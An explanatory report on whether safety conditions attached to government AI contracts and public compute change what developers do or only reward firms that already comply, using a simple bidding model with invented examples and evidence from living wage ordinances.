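# Safety conditions on government AI contracts and public compute: do they reward firms that already comply?

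## What a purchasing condition is and whom it can reward

A purchasing condition is a requirement about a supplier's conduct that a government attaches to a public contract, subsidy or service. Governments often set such conditions. For example, a city may require its cleaning contractor to pay a living wage, and a defence ministry may require its suppliers to guard their networks. Governments have begun to write purchasing conditions into contracts for artificial intelligence. They could also attach them to public compute, the computing power for AI that a government owns or pays for and allocates to users.

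Suppose an agency wants an AI system to answer questions about benefits, and will buy it only from a developer that has had an outside audit of its safety work. Several developers bid. The winner had its audit two years before the agency considered requiring one, because its banking customers wanted it. The agency gets an audited supplier, but its condition may not have caused any audits. It may only have moved public money to a firm that already did what the agency wanted. Every safety condition on AI contracts or public compute raises the question of whether it changes what developers do or only which developers the government rewards.

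### Where a condition enters a purchase

A competitive public purchase has several steps, and the effect of a requirement depends on the step at which it applies. The European Commission's *Buying Social* (2021), a guide for public buyers in the EU, covers product specifications, grounds for excluding or selecting bidders, comparison of bids, contract terms and subcontracting.

The strictest tool is an eligibility floor, a pass-or-fail condition that a firm must meet to receive the award. The benefits agency set a floor when it required an audit for the contract. A scored criterion is softer because it earns a bidder points in the comparison of bids but excludes nobody. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities about how they buy AI. One of them described a past IT purchase in which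 ten evaluators scored every vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the qualifications of the project team. If the agency had made the audit one of several scored criteria, an unaudited developer could still have won by doing better on the others. How strongly a scored criterion pushes firms to comply depends on its weight and on how close the bids usually are.

A contract clause binds only the winning bidder, and only from signing, so a developer without an audit can win the contract and get audited afterwards. This is easier for latecomers than a floor, but the agency has to find out after signing whether the contractor did what it promised. The cities in the interviews had to sign before they could use a system behind a vendor's paywall, and they often did not renegotiate. Some employees came to regret the terms once harms had appeared.

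US federal agencies must also check that a bidder is a "responsible" supplier before awarding a contract. Manuel (2014), in *Responsibility Determinations Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation*, explained for the Congressional Research Service that this check concerns the company itself, whereas price and qualifications belong to its offer. The check therefore seems suited to a condition on a developer's conduct. Part 9 of the *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten federal purchasing rules, lists "safety programs" among the things a bidder must have, but only those that apply to the goods or services under the contract. This wording does not obviously give the check whole-firm scope, which would cover all of a supplier's business, including models the government never buys. A bidder can also pass by showing "the ability to obtain" what it lacks.

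The firm that signs an AI contract may not be the one that trained the model. A flow-down clause requires the contractor to impose the same terms on its subcontractors. Without one, an agency that buys a chatbot from an integrator could have a contract whose safety terms don't bind the firm that trained the model. The General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency of the US government, put an AI clause with a flow-down into effect on 19 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, contractors must pass applicable requirements on to entities that handle government data, with some exceptions.

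The government can impose the same demand at several of these points. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reported that the Department of Defense recently turned the Trump administration's "unbiased AI" policy into documentation requests, solicitation language and contract terms all at once. Many purchases, however, pass through none of these points. Johnson and colleagues found that employees in many cities could buy cheap AI tools with a purchasing card, or take free ones, without competition or negotiation, and the city then accepted the vendor's terms. One city's generative AI pilot cost $5. A condition in the standard contract does not cover a purchase like that, but a separate AI review might, and three of the seven cities had set one up.

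The government can defend a condition on a contract as part of getting a sound product. When it gives away grants or computing time, it may never use anything the project produces, so the condition has to rest on what the applicant does with the resource or on the applicant's general conduct. The responsibility check in the *FAR Overhaul* covers contracts, so a compute programme needs its own rules about who may apply and who verifies applicants' answers. Free computing time appeals most to people who cannot buy enough of it. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, can ignore the offer and its conditions if it has enough data centres of its own. The government can, however, withdraw computing time in the middle of a project, which is probably easier than removing an AI system that an agency has built its work around.

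### What a condition could ask of an AI developer

Safety practices are what a developer does to limit harm from its models. Four are concrete enough to name in a contract. A dangerous-capability test checks before release whether a model has abilities that could do serious damage, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Protecting model weights means securing the numbers that training produces, since anyone who copies them has the model. A developer might make it impossible for one employee to export them alone. In an incident report, the developer tells a buyer or regulator, within a fixed time, about an event such as criminals using the model to break into a company. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes the fourth practice, an outside audit, as an independent examination of a company against established standards. An auditor might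 check whether the developer ran the tests it claims to have run.

A condition can be called a safety condition without including any of these. In March 2026 California's governor signed an order on how the state should vet AI suppliers. The Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) lists the harms on which companies would have to explain their safeguards: illegal content, biased models, and violations of civil rights and free speech. A developer could give good answers on all of them without having tested a model for dangerous capabilities.

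### Four responses

The first possibility is that the firm already complies, meaning that it would meet the condition even if the government did not impose it. Such a firm may have to do little more than find its existing documents. Under the GSA clause, contractors must check that their subcontractors can handle government data, and they may show this with existing audit or certification papers, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026).

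A firm may instead change its behavior to qualify. An induced firm meets the condition only because the award depends on it. For example, it might commission an audit to get the contract.

A firm can also comply on paper by producing the required document without changing its practice. This is easiest where the buyer relies on self-attestation, a supplier's own statement that it complies, with no prior outside check. California's planned certifications would have vendors "attest to and explain" their policies, according to Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026). Requiring an explanation helps because a detailed false explanation is riskier for the vendor than a ticked box, but someone on the buyer's side has to be able to judge it. Many of the city employees Johnson and colleagues interviewed did not know what to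 ask, and vendors left out basic facts unless asked. One team bought a chatbot service without ever discussing the risk of wrong answers with the vendor.

Finally, the firm can choose not to take part, because a purchasing condition, unlike a tax or a law, applies only to companies that want the sale. Lundberg and Marklund, in *Public procurement as an environmental policy instrument of control*, warn that if adjustment is expensive, too few suppliers will adjust and take part, and the environmental effect will be small relative to the goal.

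These responses give the terms for judging a condition. A selection effect occurs when awards shift towards already-compliant firms while no firm changes its conduct. A change effect occurs when firms alter their conduct because of the condition. Additionality is the share of firms meeting the condition that do so because of it:

additionality = induced firms ÷ (already-compliant firms + induced firms)

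Suppose ten developers could supply the benefits system, and four of them already have audits. After the agency announces its floor, two more commission audits, one submits a well-written account of its internal reviews instead, and three do not bid. Six firms meet the condition, two of them because of it, so additionality is one third. If the agency accepts the written account, its files will list seven compliant bidders out of seven, just as they would if all seven had held audits for years.

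Now suppose no other firm had commissioned an audit. Additionality is then zero, and the condition can at most move the contract from an unaudited firm to one of the original four. If one of those four would have won anyway, the contract does not move.

The measure counts every firm equally, though a single frontier developer that starts testing all its models properly could matter more than a dozen small vendors with new certificates.

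### The case for using purchasing power, and the doubt

Purchasing conditions appeal to the executive branch because it can impose them without a new statute. Morgan Lewis' *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026) describes California's order as putting safeguards into state contracts without imposing a general legal obligation. Bloomberg Government's opinion piece *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* argues that vendors cannot afford to leave the California market. That argument is premature, because the order gave two state departments 120 days to submit recommendations and created no immediately binding obligations for private companies (DLA Piper, 2026).

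A new administration can undo what the previous one ordered. Johnson and colleagues note that the Trump administration revoked its predecessor's memo on how federal agencies should govern AI. An administration can also use the same power against a developer's safety limits. The Bloomberg Government piece reports that the Department of Defense flagged Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, as a supply chain risk after the company refused to support certain surveillance and weapons uses.

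The government's share of a supplier's own sales matters more to that supplier than the total the government spends. Public buyers in the EU spend over 14% of its GDP, according to the European Commission, and Moreira Tomei and colleagues put the US military's annual budget at $916 billion. But the sectors that the Commission singles out for heavy public buying are civil engineering, healthcare and transport.

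The most ambitious hope for a condition on public contracts is that it becomes the standard for the whole market. A firm that has changed its process for one big customer may find it cheaper to use that process for everyone. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses cybersecurity as its model, saying that the US government's buying power made its cybersecurity framework a "de facto standard" worldwide. Its source is the government's own summary of responses to a request for comments, which is decent evidence that people use the framework but weaker evidence that government contracts are the reason. Researchers at IIIEE, an environmental economics institute at Lund University, found cases where practices from public purchasing spread to private buyers. They also found that the impact grows when authorities work together and combine purchasing with labelling schemes and industry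 dialogue, so purchasing alone does not account for all of it.

The basic doubt about purchasing conditions comes from economists who have studied green purchasing. Lundberg, Marklund and Strömbäck (2015), in *Is Environmental Policy by Public Procurement Effective?*, conclude on theoretical grounds that its potential is limited and that it can even be counterproductive. Polluting firms have nothing to change if their technology already meets the buyer's standard, and they won't bid if the standard is too far beyond it. In AI, a Californian statute has required developers of large models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents since 1 January 2026, as DLA Piper notes, so requiring the same things in a contract adds little. Standards that are too demanding are a worry for small firms in particular. Moreira Tomei and colleagues concede that the cost of meeting procurement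 rules keeps some competitors out, which would leave more of the market to the large suppliers that can pay it.

### Why compliant winners do not prove failure

Looking at who won contracts isn't enough to show whether a safety condition changed what firms do. Even if most winners had audits beforehand, the condition may have done more than select firms that already complied.

A firm that seems to have complied before a tender may have done so because it knew the condition was coming. The OECD's *A need to reinforce interactions between the public and the private sector* advises authorities to tell the market about green requirements as early as possible, so that suppliers can adapt before the tender. If a buyer of AI did the same, a developer could hear of an audit requirement in January, have its audit in the summer, bid in the autumn and be recorded as already compliant. The fair baseline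 is the day before firms first heard of the condition, which may be long before the tender opened.

Contract winners are also a poor sample of the developers a condition affects. In the example with ten developers, the two that commissioned audits may both lose to one of the four that already had them. The list of winners would then show no change, although two more developers now have audits.

A developer that complied in the past is not necessarily already compliant in the sense defined above. Every audit costs money, and a developer whose rivals skip theirs might stop commissioning its own without the condition. If the prospect of a contract is why it continues, it counts as induced, even though outsiders would see no change in its conduct.

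If the agency only wanted a benefits system from a careful developer, a floor with zero additionality is enough. Selection is a failure only if the agency also wanted to change the industry, and perhaps not always then. If public money helps careful firms take customers from careless ones, practice across the market improves even though no firm has changed. That would require contracts that are large relative to the market.

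It is also easy to credit a condition with a change it did not cause. A winner that had its first audit a month after the announcement may have done so for a private customer, or because a new law was coming. Nobody can directly observe what the same firm would have done without the condition, so researchers have to estimate it, for instance by comparing firms that faced the condition with similar firms that did not, starting before either group had heard of it.

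## Which firms change when a condition is attached

A firm that doesn't yet meet a condition has to decide whether the contract is worth the cost of meeting it. A simple model of that decision helps predict which firms a condition will induce to comply, and helps explain why there are often so few.

Let c_i be what firm i must spend to comply before it can bid. The contract brings the winner a profit of V, and n eligible firms have equal chances of winning, so the right to bid is worth V/n on average. Compliance may also bring benefits that don't depend on the contract, such as private customers who want an audited supplier. Call these s. The firm complies if

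V/n + s ≥ c_i

V is the firm's profit on the contract, not the contract's price, so a $100 million contract with a 10% margin has a V of $10 million. If seven eligible bidders are equally likely to win, each can expect about $1.4 million from it, so a $2 million audit isn't worth commissioning for that contract alone.

The inequality simplifies a rule from the economics of green procurement, which studies public purchases with environmental conditions. Lundberg, Marklund and colleagues (2015) assume in *Using Public Procurement to Implement Environmental Policy* that a supplier bids if its margin over production cost, multiplied by its chance of winning, at least covers the cost of preparing the bid and adapting to the criteria. Firms differ in how much they still have to adapt, and a firm that has already made the investment may not have to adapt at all.

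### Ten firms and one contract

In an invented example, ten developers could supply a government with an AI system. Five already have the audit the government requires. The other five would have to spend $0.5 million, $1 million, $3 million, $8 million and $40 million to get one. The audit would bring them no other benefit, so s = 0.

With V = $10 million, the two firms with the lowest compliance costs comply. Seven firms are then eligible, and each expects $1.43 million, which is enough to cover the cost of complying for each of those two. The next firm would be the eighth to qualify, and it doesn't comply because its expected share of $1.25 million is far below its cost of $3 million. Two of the seven eligible firms therefore changed because of the condition, so additionality is 2/7.

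Tripling V to $30 million induces only one more firm to comply. Eight firms are then eligible, each expects $3.75 million, and additionality is 3/8. The contract would have to yield a profit of $72 million to induce the developer with the $8 million cost, and $400 million to induce the last developer. If the firms with the worst practices also have the highest costs, as seems likely, they will be the last to comply.

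The condition also moves money between the firms. If all ten could bid for the $10 million contract, each would expect $1 million. Under the condition, the five already-compliant firms expect $1.43 million each without doing anything new. The two induced firms expect $0.93 million and $0.43 million after paying for their audits, so the condition leaves both worse off. Already-compliant firms therefore have a reason to lobby for conditions that match their existing practice.

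With V back at $10 million and a tougher standard, two of the ten firms already comply. Three that met the old standard must spend $1 million each to meet the new one, and the other five would have to spend $2 million, $4 million, $6 million, $15 million and $45 million. Five firms end up eligible, with an expected $2 million each. A sixth would expect $1.67 million, less than the $2 million it would have to spend. Additionality rises to 3/5, but the two weaker firms that complied because of the old standard do not meet the new one, so the number of firms with audits falls from seven to five.

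Whether this is a good trade depends on which developers pose the most danger. If the strongest firms also train the most dangerous models, three better audits among them may be worth more than two basic audits elsewhere. The tougher standard is the worse choice if the main danger comes from developers that have no audit.

Economists have found the same dilemma in green procurement. Lundberg and colleagues show that if the cost of adapting rises at an increasing rate as the standard gets stricter, the number of firms that drop out does too. But a low standard may give firms little or no reason to invest. In *Assessment of Green Public Procurement as a Policy Tool*, Brännlund, Lundberg and Marklund give the example of an eco-label that nearly every firm in a market already holds. They also point out that a tender sets the same requirement for every bidder, so nothing ensures that the firms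 that can improve most cheaply are the ones that improve.

The other benefits, s, have a less obvious effect. Suppose that at the original standard an audit is worth $2 million to each firm for reasons unrelated to the contract. Eight firms now have audits, because the firm with the $3 million cost can expect $1.25 million from the contract plus the $2 million. But the firms with costs of $0.5 million and $1 million would have commissioned audits anyway. That makes seven already-compliant firms and one induced firm, for an additionality of 1/8. A condition induces only the firms for which

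s < c_i ≤ V/n + s

A condition changes the behavior of firms for which compliance costs more than it is worth without the contract, but less than it is worth with it. When private demand for audits grows, more firms comply, but fewer of them do so because of the condition. If the condition itself creates some of the outside benefit of complying, for example because other governments copy it, the government can also claim credit for the firms that comply for that benefit.

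| Case | Already-compliant firms | Induced firms | Expected share of V per eligible firm | Additionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original standard, V = $10 million | 5 | 2 | $1.43 million | 2/7 |
| Original standard, V = $30 million | 5 | 3 | $3.75 million | 3/8 |
| Tougher standard, V = $10 million | 2 | 3 | $2 million | 3/5 |
| Original standard, V = $10 million, s = $2 million | 7 | 1 | $1.25 million | 1/8 |

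### When firms compete on price

Assuming equal chances overstates newcomers' prospects. Price matters in most tenders, and a firm that still has to pay for an audit must account for that cost in its bid, while a firm that paid for its audit years ago can ignore it.

Suppose an already-compliant firm can deliver the system for $20 million. An unaudited rival could do it for $18 million but would first need a $3 million audit. The compliant firm can bid as low as $20 million, so the rival must bid slightly less to win. It would then make about $2 million on the work, which is less than the audit costs, so it stays out. If it could do the work for $16 million, it would make about $4 million and the audit would be worth paying for. The rival complies and wins only if its cost advantage in everything else exceeds its compliance cost, c_i. If the two firms are otherwise equally efficient, any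 compliance cost means the already-compliant firm wins. We should therefore expect a selection effect by default, unless the non-compliant firms are a good deal cheaper or better at the work.

The already-compliant firm may also respond to a newcomer by bidding lower. Arozamena and Cantillon (2004), in *Investment Incentives in Procurement Auctions*, studied firms that can invest in cutting their costs before a sealed-bid auction in which the winner is paid its bid. The firms invest too little because they expect investment to bring fiercer competition. In a 1999 draft, Arozamena and Cantillon also said that laggards have less incentive than leaders to invest. Something similar could happen with compliance, since rivals would learn from a newcomer's audit that they have another competitor, and V would shrink just as the newcomer became eligible. But the result is about cost-cutting, and Ceesay,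 Doni and Menicucci (2026), in *Investments in First-Price and Second-Price Procurement Auctions*, call its assumptions "somewhat restrictive". It is therefore only a reason to suspect that V/n overstates a newcomer's reward.

A scored criterion gives a non-compliant firm even less reason to change, because the firm can still win without complying. Its incentive depends on how much compliance improves its chance of winning. If an audit raises a developer's chance of a $10 million profit from 8% to 12%, the audit is worth $400,000 to the developer, which is too little to induce even the firm with the lowest compliance cost among the five in the example.

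Scoring can reward firms for going beyond a minimum. Marron (2004), in *Greener Public Purchasing as an Environmental Policy Instrument*, mentions price preferences and reserved contracts for suppliers that exceed official pollution standards. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose a related scheme in which a regulator bars every model below a compliance threshold, pairs the remaining models at random and gives a bonus to the developer of the more compliant model in each pair. In equilibrium, developers exceed the threshold. Bornstein and colleagues report 20% higher compliance and 15% higher participation than under baseline schemes, though their scheme is not in use.

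Their model is a poor guide to public contracts in two respects. It lets every developer that passes deploy its AI model, whereas most bidders for a public contract win nothing. It also assumes that all developers face the same price for a given level of compliance and that none has already paid it, so it cannot show a selection effect.

### Paying before or after the award

An eligibility floor makes firms spend money on compliance before they know whether they will win, and the losers don't get it back. A contract clause can instead give the winner time to comply after signing. A firm then compares its compliance cost with the whole profit, rather than the profit multiplied by its chance of winning, and bids if V + s ≥ c_i.

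In the original example, with V = $10 million and s = 0, four of the five non-compliant firms could now afford to bid, including the one that needs $8 million. But only the winner has to change. With nine bidders and equal chances, a non-compliant firm wins four times in nine, so the clause changes 0.44 firms on average, while the floor changed two for certain. Price competition would lower this average further, because a firm that must spend $8 million after winning has to bid higher to recover the money.

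A clause therefore suits a government that signs many contracts with different developers, since each winner has to comply. It also suits cases where compliance is so expensive that no firm would pay for it just for a chance of winning. For a single large contract with several capable bidders, a floor that firms must meet to bid will probably change more of them, though some will pay for audits and not win the contract.

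The timing of the buyer's checks also matters. In *When Does It Pay to Delay Supplier Qualification?*, Wan, Beil and Katok (2012) studied a buyer that has an approved supplier and an unapproved newcomer. The cost in their model is the buyer's cost of vetting the newcomer, not the newcomer's cost of compliance. If the buyer vets the newcomer only after the auction, it avoids paying to vet a firm whose bid is uncompetitive. But the approved supplier then knows it can lose the auction and still get the contract, because the newcomer may fail the check. In the theory, approved suppliers with high costs bid less aggressively or not at all. Participants in laboratory experiments behaved broadly as predicted, although those playing the approved supplier bid somewhat more aggressively than they should have. A government that lets developers prove their safety practices after the bidding could get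 less competitive prices from already-compliant developers for the same reason.

### Lapses, later contracts and false claims

The model so far has one contract and no cost to staying compliant. In practice, firms must renew audits and pay security staff. Suppose two of the five already-compliant firms in the original example each pay $1.2 million to keep their audits current, and would stop if no contract required it. Each firm's expected share is $1.43 million, which covers that cost, so both stay compliant. Those two firms count as induced, so additionality is 4/7, twice the figure from a before-and-after comparison.

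These firms comply only because of the contract, so they could stop if their expected share of it fell. If two more firms qualified, nine would be eligible and the expected share would fall to $1.11 million. One of the two firms would then do better to let its audit lapse.

Later contracts strengthen the incentive, because a firm can often pay for compliance once and bid several times. Three contracts in a row with a V of $10 million each are worth about as much to a bidder as one with a V of $30 million, which is enough to induce the firm with the $3 million cost to comply. But the firm has to believe that the condition will last. If it sees an even chance that a new administration will drop the condition after the first contract, compliance lets it compete for only $20 million of expected profit. Its share of that is $2.5 million, less than the $3 million cost, so it stays out.

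*Sequential procurement auctions and their effect on investment decisions* (2015) models a buyer that purchases two projects one after the other, and finds that this can create strong incentives to invest in reducing costs. The firm that can invest before the second auction is the winner of the first, so repeated purchases may also help an early leader stay ahead.

Because firms respond to the prospect of future rewards, there is good reason not to judge a condition by its additionality (how much it changes firms' behavior) in a single tender. A government could score very well on that measure by paying only firms that do not yet comply, but developers would soon learn to delay their audits until someone offered to pay for them. If the government reliably favors developers that are already careful, a developer has a reason to become careful before any particular contract is offered.

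False claims can undo all of this. If a false statement of compliance costs $0.1 million to write and nobody checks it, each of the five non-compliant firms would rather lie than comply, so all ten firms bid and none changes. The original outcome returns only if a firm that lies expects to lose about $1.2 million from being caught. If the government catches one false statement in ten, the penalty has to be $12 million, which is more than the profit on the whole contract.

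Governments don't always intend to check whether suppliers keep their promises. Lundberg and colleagues collected 337 Swedish tenders for cleaning services from 2009 and 2010, and in only 10% of them did the authority signal that it would monitor the supplier's environmental commitments.

An honest firm runs a different risk, that it will spend money on compliance and still fail the buyer's test. Of the 341 potential suppliers in the Swedish data, 188 had at least one bid disqualified. Bids could be disqualified for failing any mandatory requirement, not just the environmental ones, but the disqualifications suggest that firms often misjudge what a buyer will accept. A developer that doubts whether its audit will satisfy an agency must discount V/n accordingly, so vague conditions induce fewer firms to comply than clear ones of the same strictness.

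### What the government pays, and what happens in the rest of the market

The government tends to pay for firms' compliance spending through the contract price. *Auctions with Entry* (McAfee and McMillan, 1987) analyzes auctions in which anyone can bid after paying a fixed entry cost. Firms keep entering until their expected profit is no higher than that cost. The winner's expected profit therefore equals the entry costs of all the bidders combined, so the buyer pays for the losers' preparations too. If seven identical developers each needed a $1 million audit to bid, the price would have to leave the winner with about $7 million. When some of the bidders already have audits, part of that margin is a windfall.

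In McAfee and McMillan's model, a higher entry cost also reduces the number of bidders and leaves the buyer worse off. Brännlund and colleagues warn that weaker competition could cancel out the environmental gains from a green condition. But Levin and Smith (1994), in *Equilibrium in Auctions with Entry*, found that too many potential bidders can raise coordination costs, and that the party running the auction can benefit from having fewer of them.

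The government could pay for the compliance of firms that can't afford it. McAfee and McMillan discuss a US Department of Defense policy of subsidizing a second weapons producer so that the first would face competition. On their assumptions the subsidy is unwarranted, because the number of firms that enter without it is already right for the buyer's costs. Their model does not include benefits to the public, which give a government that wants more developers audited a reason to subsidize audits.

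A condition that merely selects firms that already comply improves practice only if those firms displace others from the wider market. Marron (1997), in *Buying Green*, worked out when government purchases can shift that market. If each extra unit costs more to produce than the last, private buyers partly cancel out the government's choice. For instance, an audited developer short of data-center capacity might serve the government and raise its prices for everyone else, sending some private customers to an unaudited rival. If producing more lowers the cost per unit, the private market may reinforce the government's choice. An AI developer could be in either position, depending on whether capacity or the fixed cost of training limits it more. Marron also found that green purchasing can change total production, in some circumstances enough to increase environmental costs.

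### What a study has to observe

Suppose that a year after a government announced its condition, seven of the ten developers that could supply it have audits. To estimate additionality, researchers subtract the firms that would have had audits anyway. If five of ten similar developers that never faced the condition have audits by then, the estimate is (7 − 5)/7, or 2/7. If six do, perhaps because insurers have started to ask for audits, it falls to 1/7. If only three do because others let their audits lapse, it rises to 4/7. The comparison works only if the second group didn't expect to face the condition soon.

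Such a study has to record the actual practices of every firm that could have bid, from before the first rumor of the condition until after the contract ends. To explain the result and predict what a different condition would do, researchers would also need c_i, V, n and s. The number of eligible bidders is often on record. Compliance costs are much harder to get because firms keep them private, and a firm that wants a weaker standard has a reason to exaggerate them.

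Most procurement records contain bids, which are a weak substitute for data on whether firms changed to meet a condition. Lundberg and colleagues could see who bid and who qualified, but had to infer expected profit from the decision to bid. If the number of bidders stays the same after a condition is added, additionality could be zero because every firm already met the condition, or one because every firm paid to meet it.

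## Living wage clauses and what contractors already paid

Researchers can see which firms changed under living wage ordinances more easily than under most purchasing conditions, because they can ask a contractor what it used to pay. A living wage ordinance is a local law that makes firms with city contracts, leases or subsidies pay their workers more than the ordinary minimum wage. Baltimore passed the first one in a major US city in 1994, and about 140 cities and counties had one by May 2006, according to Brookings (2016).

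A wage requirement should also be easier for newcomers to meet than an audit they must pay for before bidding. A cleaning company usually has to pay the living wage only after it wins the contract, and a rival that already pays it has the same weekly cost. If a large share of contractors still turn out to have changed nothing, the cost of getting ready to bid is probably not the reason.

### Whom the ordinances cover

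*The Economic Impact of Living Wage Ordinances* (Brenner, 2004) reports that 77% of the ordinances in force at the end of 2002 set a wage for service contractors and 38% set one for firms receiving economic development assistance, such as tax breaks. The ordinances almost always exclude firms that sell the city supplies or equipment. *Living Wage Laws in Practice* (Brenner and Luce, 2005) adds that many ordinances apply only to contracts above a certain value or to particular trades, such as cleaning and security, and that many exempt nonprofits.

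Elmore (2003), in *Living Wage Laws & Communities*, notes that employers typically owe the living wage only for the time that employees spend on publicly funded work. A guard who spends the morning in a city library and the afternoon in a private office block may earn it only for the morning. At subsidized firms, the wage usually applies to everyone at the subsidized site, but not to the rest of the company.

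In 1997, Los Angeles passed one of the broadest living wage ordinances. According to *Examining the Evidence* (Fairris, Runsten and colleagues, 2015), it covers service contractors, businesses that run concessions or lease city property, firms that receive $1 million or more in development subsidies, and the subcontractors of all of these. In 2004–05 these employers had to pay $10.03 an hour, or $8.78 plus $1.25 towards health benefits, and give 12 paid days off a year. The obligation begins when the city signs, renews or amends an agreement, so it reached different contractors in different years.

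The ordinance exempts construction, as well as service contracts worth less than $25,000 or lasting less than three months. A business that leases city property can apply for a waiver if it has no more than seven employees and revenue below a threshold ($391,637 in 2004–05), but a service contractor of the same size cannot. Most nonprofits are exempt if their chief executive earns less than eight times as much as their lowest-paid worker. A union can also agree to override the ordinance in its contract with an employer, typically accepting a lower wage in return for better benefits.

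### What the wage cost the cities

In a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy organization that works with coalitions on job quality, Elmore examined how living wage ordinances had affected city finances. The study began with 29 localities that seemed likely to have data, but nine of them, including Boston and Detroit, had nothing usable. For the other 20, Elmore interviewed administrators and lawmakers and read the localities' own reviews, using more than one source per place where possible. The officials were assessing a program that they or their colleagues ran, and cities that keep good records may also enforce their ordinances better than most.

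Fourteen of the localities could report how the cost of their service contracts had changed. In most of them, the increase was less than 0.1% of the city's budget. New Haven reported an increase of $20,000 on a budget of $511 million, and Berkeley, at the top of the range, reported $229,000 on $290 million, or 0.079%. The Economic Policy Institute also cites the figure of less than 0.1% in its summary of the research, as evidence that living wage laws cost cities little.

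A few contracts became much more expensive. Hartford's security guard contract went up by 30.5%, and Warren's cleaning contract by 22%. Berkeley's security contract more than doubled, from $55,000 to $114,000.

The small percentages show that cities could afford the ordinances, but they are almost no help in estimating how many contractors changed their pay. A city budget also pays for police officers, roads and much else that the ordinance doesn't affect, so the percentage would be tiny even if every covered contractor had doubled its wages. In Hartford, the reported increase for all city contracts was $160,000, or 0.038% of the budget. Apparently all of it came from one security contract, the first that the ordinance covered, which rose by $160,392.

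Alexandria, Virginia, spent about $265,000 more under its living wage clause, which was 0.067% of the city budget and 0.33% of the purchasing budget. The increase was much larger relative to the covered contracts, whose costs rose by an average of 10.6%.

Even the price of a contract doesn't show whether the contractor already paid a living wage, because the contractor may absorb the raise. At San Jose's convention center, the living wage added 4% to labor costs but only 1.5% to the cost of the contract. Hayward reported a cost increase of 0.006% of its budget, although its auditor reviewed the payroll records of every covered service contractor and concluded that they had changed their pay scales without asking the city for more money. Ypsilanti Township reported no cost increase, but only one covered contract there needed a change, a small raise for one temporary employee.

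Four cities forecast their costs assuming that contractors would pass on the full wage increase. Their costs actually rose by 30% to about 50% less than forecast. Elmore thinks contractors absorbed part of the cost, and Pasadena did negotiate a split in which contractors took on nearly half. But the forecasts could also have been too high because fewer workers than expected earned less than the living wage, in which case fewer firms had to raise wages. The totals are consistent with either explanation.

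Elmore gives a reason to think many contractors already paid enough. In most cities, only a handful of covered contracts, typically for cleaning and guarding buildings, employed large numbers of people below the living wage. Counties that buy home care and childcare from nonprofits were different. Dane County in Wisconsin added $676,000 to its human services budget between 2001 and 2002 to raise the pay of about 645 full-time workers to $8.53 an hour. The nonprofits had little profit to absorb the cost, so the county paid for the raises it had required.

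### Subsidized firms that already paid more

Elmore also looked at ten cities that made the living wage a condition of business subsidies. Officials in Minneapolis, Warren, Ypsilanti and Ypsilanti Township reported that every job at the firms they were trying to attract, mostly in industry and technology, already paid the living wage. Only two of the ten cities could name a recruited firm that had raised pay to qualify. In Duluth a health maintenance organization raised pay for 95 workers, and in Toledo a telephone answering company did so for 25.

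Several officials said the ordinance put in writing a preference they already had. In the 1970s, when its unemployment was among the highest in the country, Duluth took any employer it could get. By the 1990s it could be choosier, and its development manager described the ordinance as a way to "formalize a strategy" of seeking better-paid jobs. The city now subsidizes only firms, such as software and healthcare companies, that add better-paid jobs. The ordinance may help future officials keep to that policy, but the city had started choosing better-paying firms for other reasons.

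Elmore found one project across the ten cities that fell through because of the living wage law. A supermarket turned down a San Francisco subsidy because it didn't want to file the wage reports, though it said it already paid the living wage. If that was true, the reporting requirement deterred a firm that already complied with the wage standard.

### Los Angeles, where researchers counted the firms

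Fairris and colleagues came closest to measuring additionality. Using the city's enforcement database, they identified contracts with low-wage workers, excluded firms whose pay and benefits already met the standard, and drew a random sample of the rest. Between 2001 and 2003 they interviewed managers at 82 firms and 320 workers at those firms. For comparison, they used a separate survey of 210 firms in similar industries that the ordinance did not cover.

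The ordinance covered an estimated 475 firms with 22,000 jobs, and an estimated 148 of those firms had to raise pay. They gave compulsory raises in 7,735 jobs and voluntary raises in another 1,849, mostly to keep more senior workers' pay above that of workers who had just received raises. In total, 44% of covered jobs got a raise.

| Los Angeles, compulsory raises | Had to raise pay | Covered by the ordinance | Share |
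|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 148 | 475 | 31% |
| Jobs | 7,735 | 22,000 | 35% |
| Jobs outside the airlines | 7,735 | about 15,800 | 49% |

More than two thirds of the covered firms already paid the required wage, so additionality was about 31% if every firm counts equally. The airlines, which lease terminals from the city, account for about 6,200 of the jobs that needed no raise. Excluding them, the share of jobs with a compulsory raise is almost half. Fairris and colleagues assumed that no airline raised pay, based on two interviews and a city analysis of payroll records, so the true share may be slightly higher.

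The changes were concentrated in a few large employers. Airline service companies, which supply baggage handlers and wheelchair attendants, made up 3% of the firms that had to raise pay but had 30% of the jobs with compulsory raises. Security and parking companies made up another 6% of the firms and had 31% of the jobs. Excluding these roughly 13 companies would barely change additionality measured by number of firms, even though they had about three fifths of the jobs with compulsory raises.

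Small firms were underrepresented among those that had to change. Of the affected workplaces, 43% had fewer than 20 employees, compared with 83% in similar industries across Los Angeles County. More than a third had at least 100 employees, compared with about 2% in the county. The exemptions for small leases and contracts probably explain some of this, and city contracts may tend to go to bigger firms. The survey cannot show whether the ordinance drove small firms away, because it left out firms that had stopped working for the city.

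There is good evidence that the raises at the 148 firms were a change effect, at least for pay, and would not have happened anyway. The researchers asked managers what they would pay a new worker if there were no ordinance, and the average answer was $7.32 an hour. Managers could have understated this figure to exaggerate what the law had cost them, but it closely matches the $7.34 that firms in the comparison group were actually paying new workers.

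The ordinance changed pay at 148 firms but health benefits at only ten. Those ten improved or extended plans they already had, and no firm without a health plan started one because of the ordinance. An employer that contributed to health benefits could deduct $1.25 from the hourly wage, but individual coverage cost an average of $1.49 an hour for a full-time worker in 2003.

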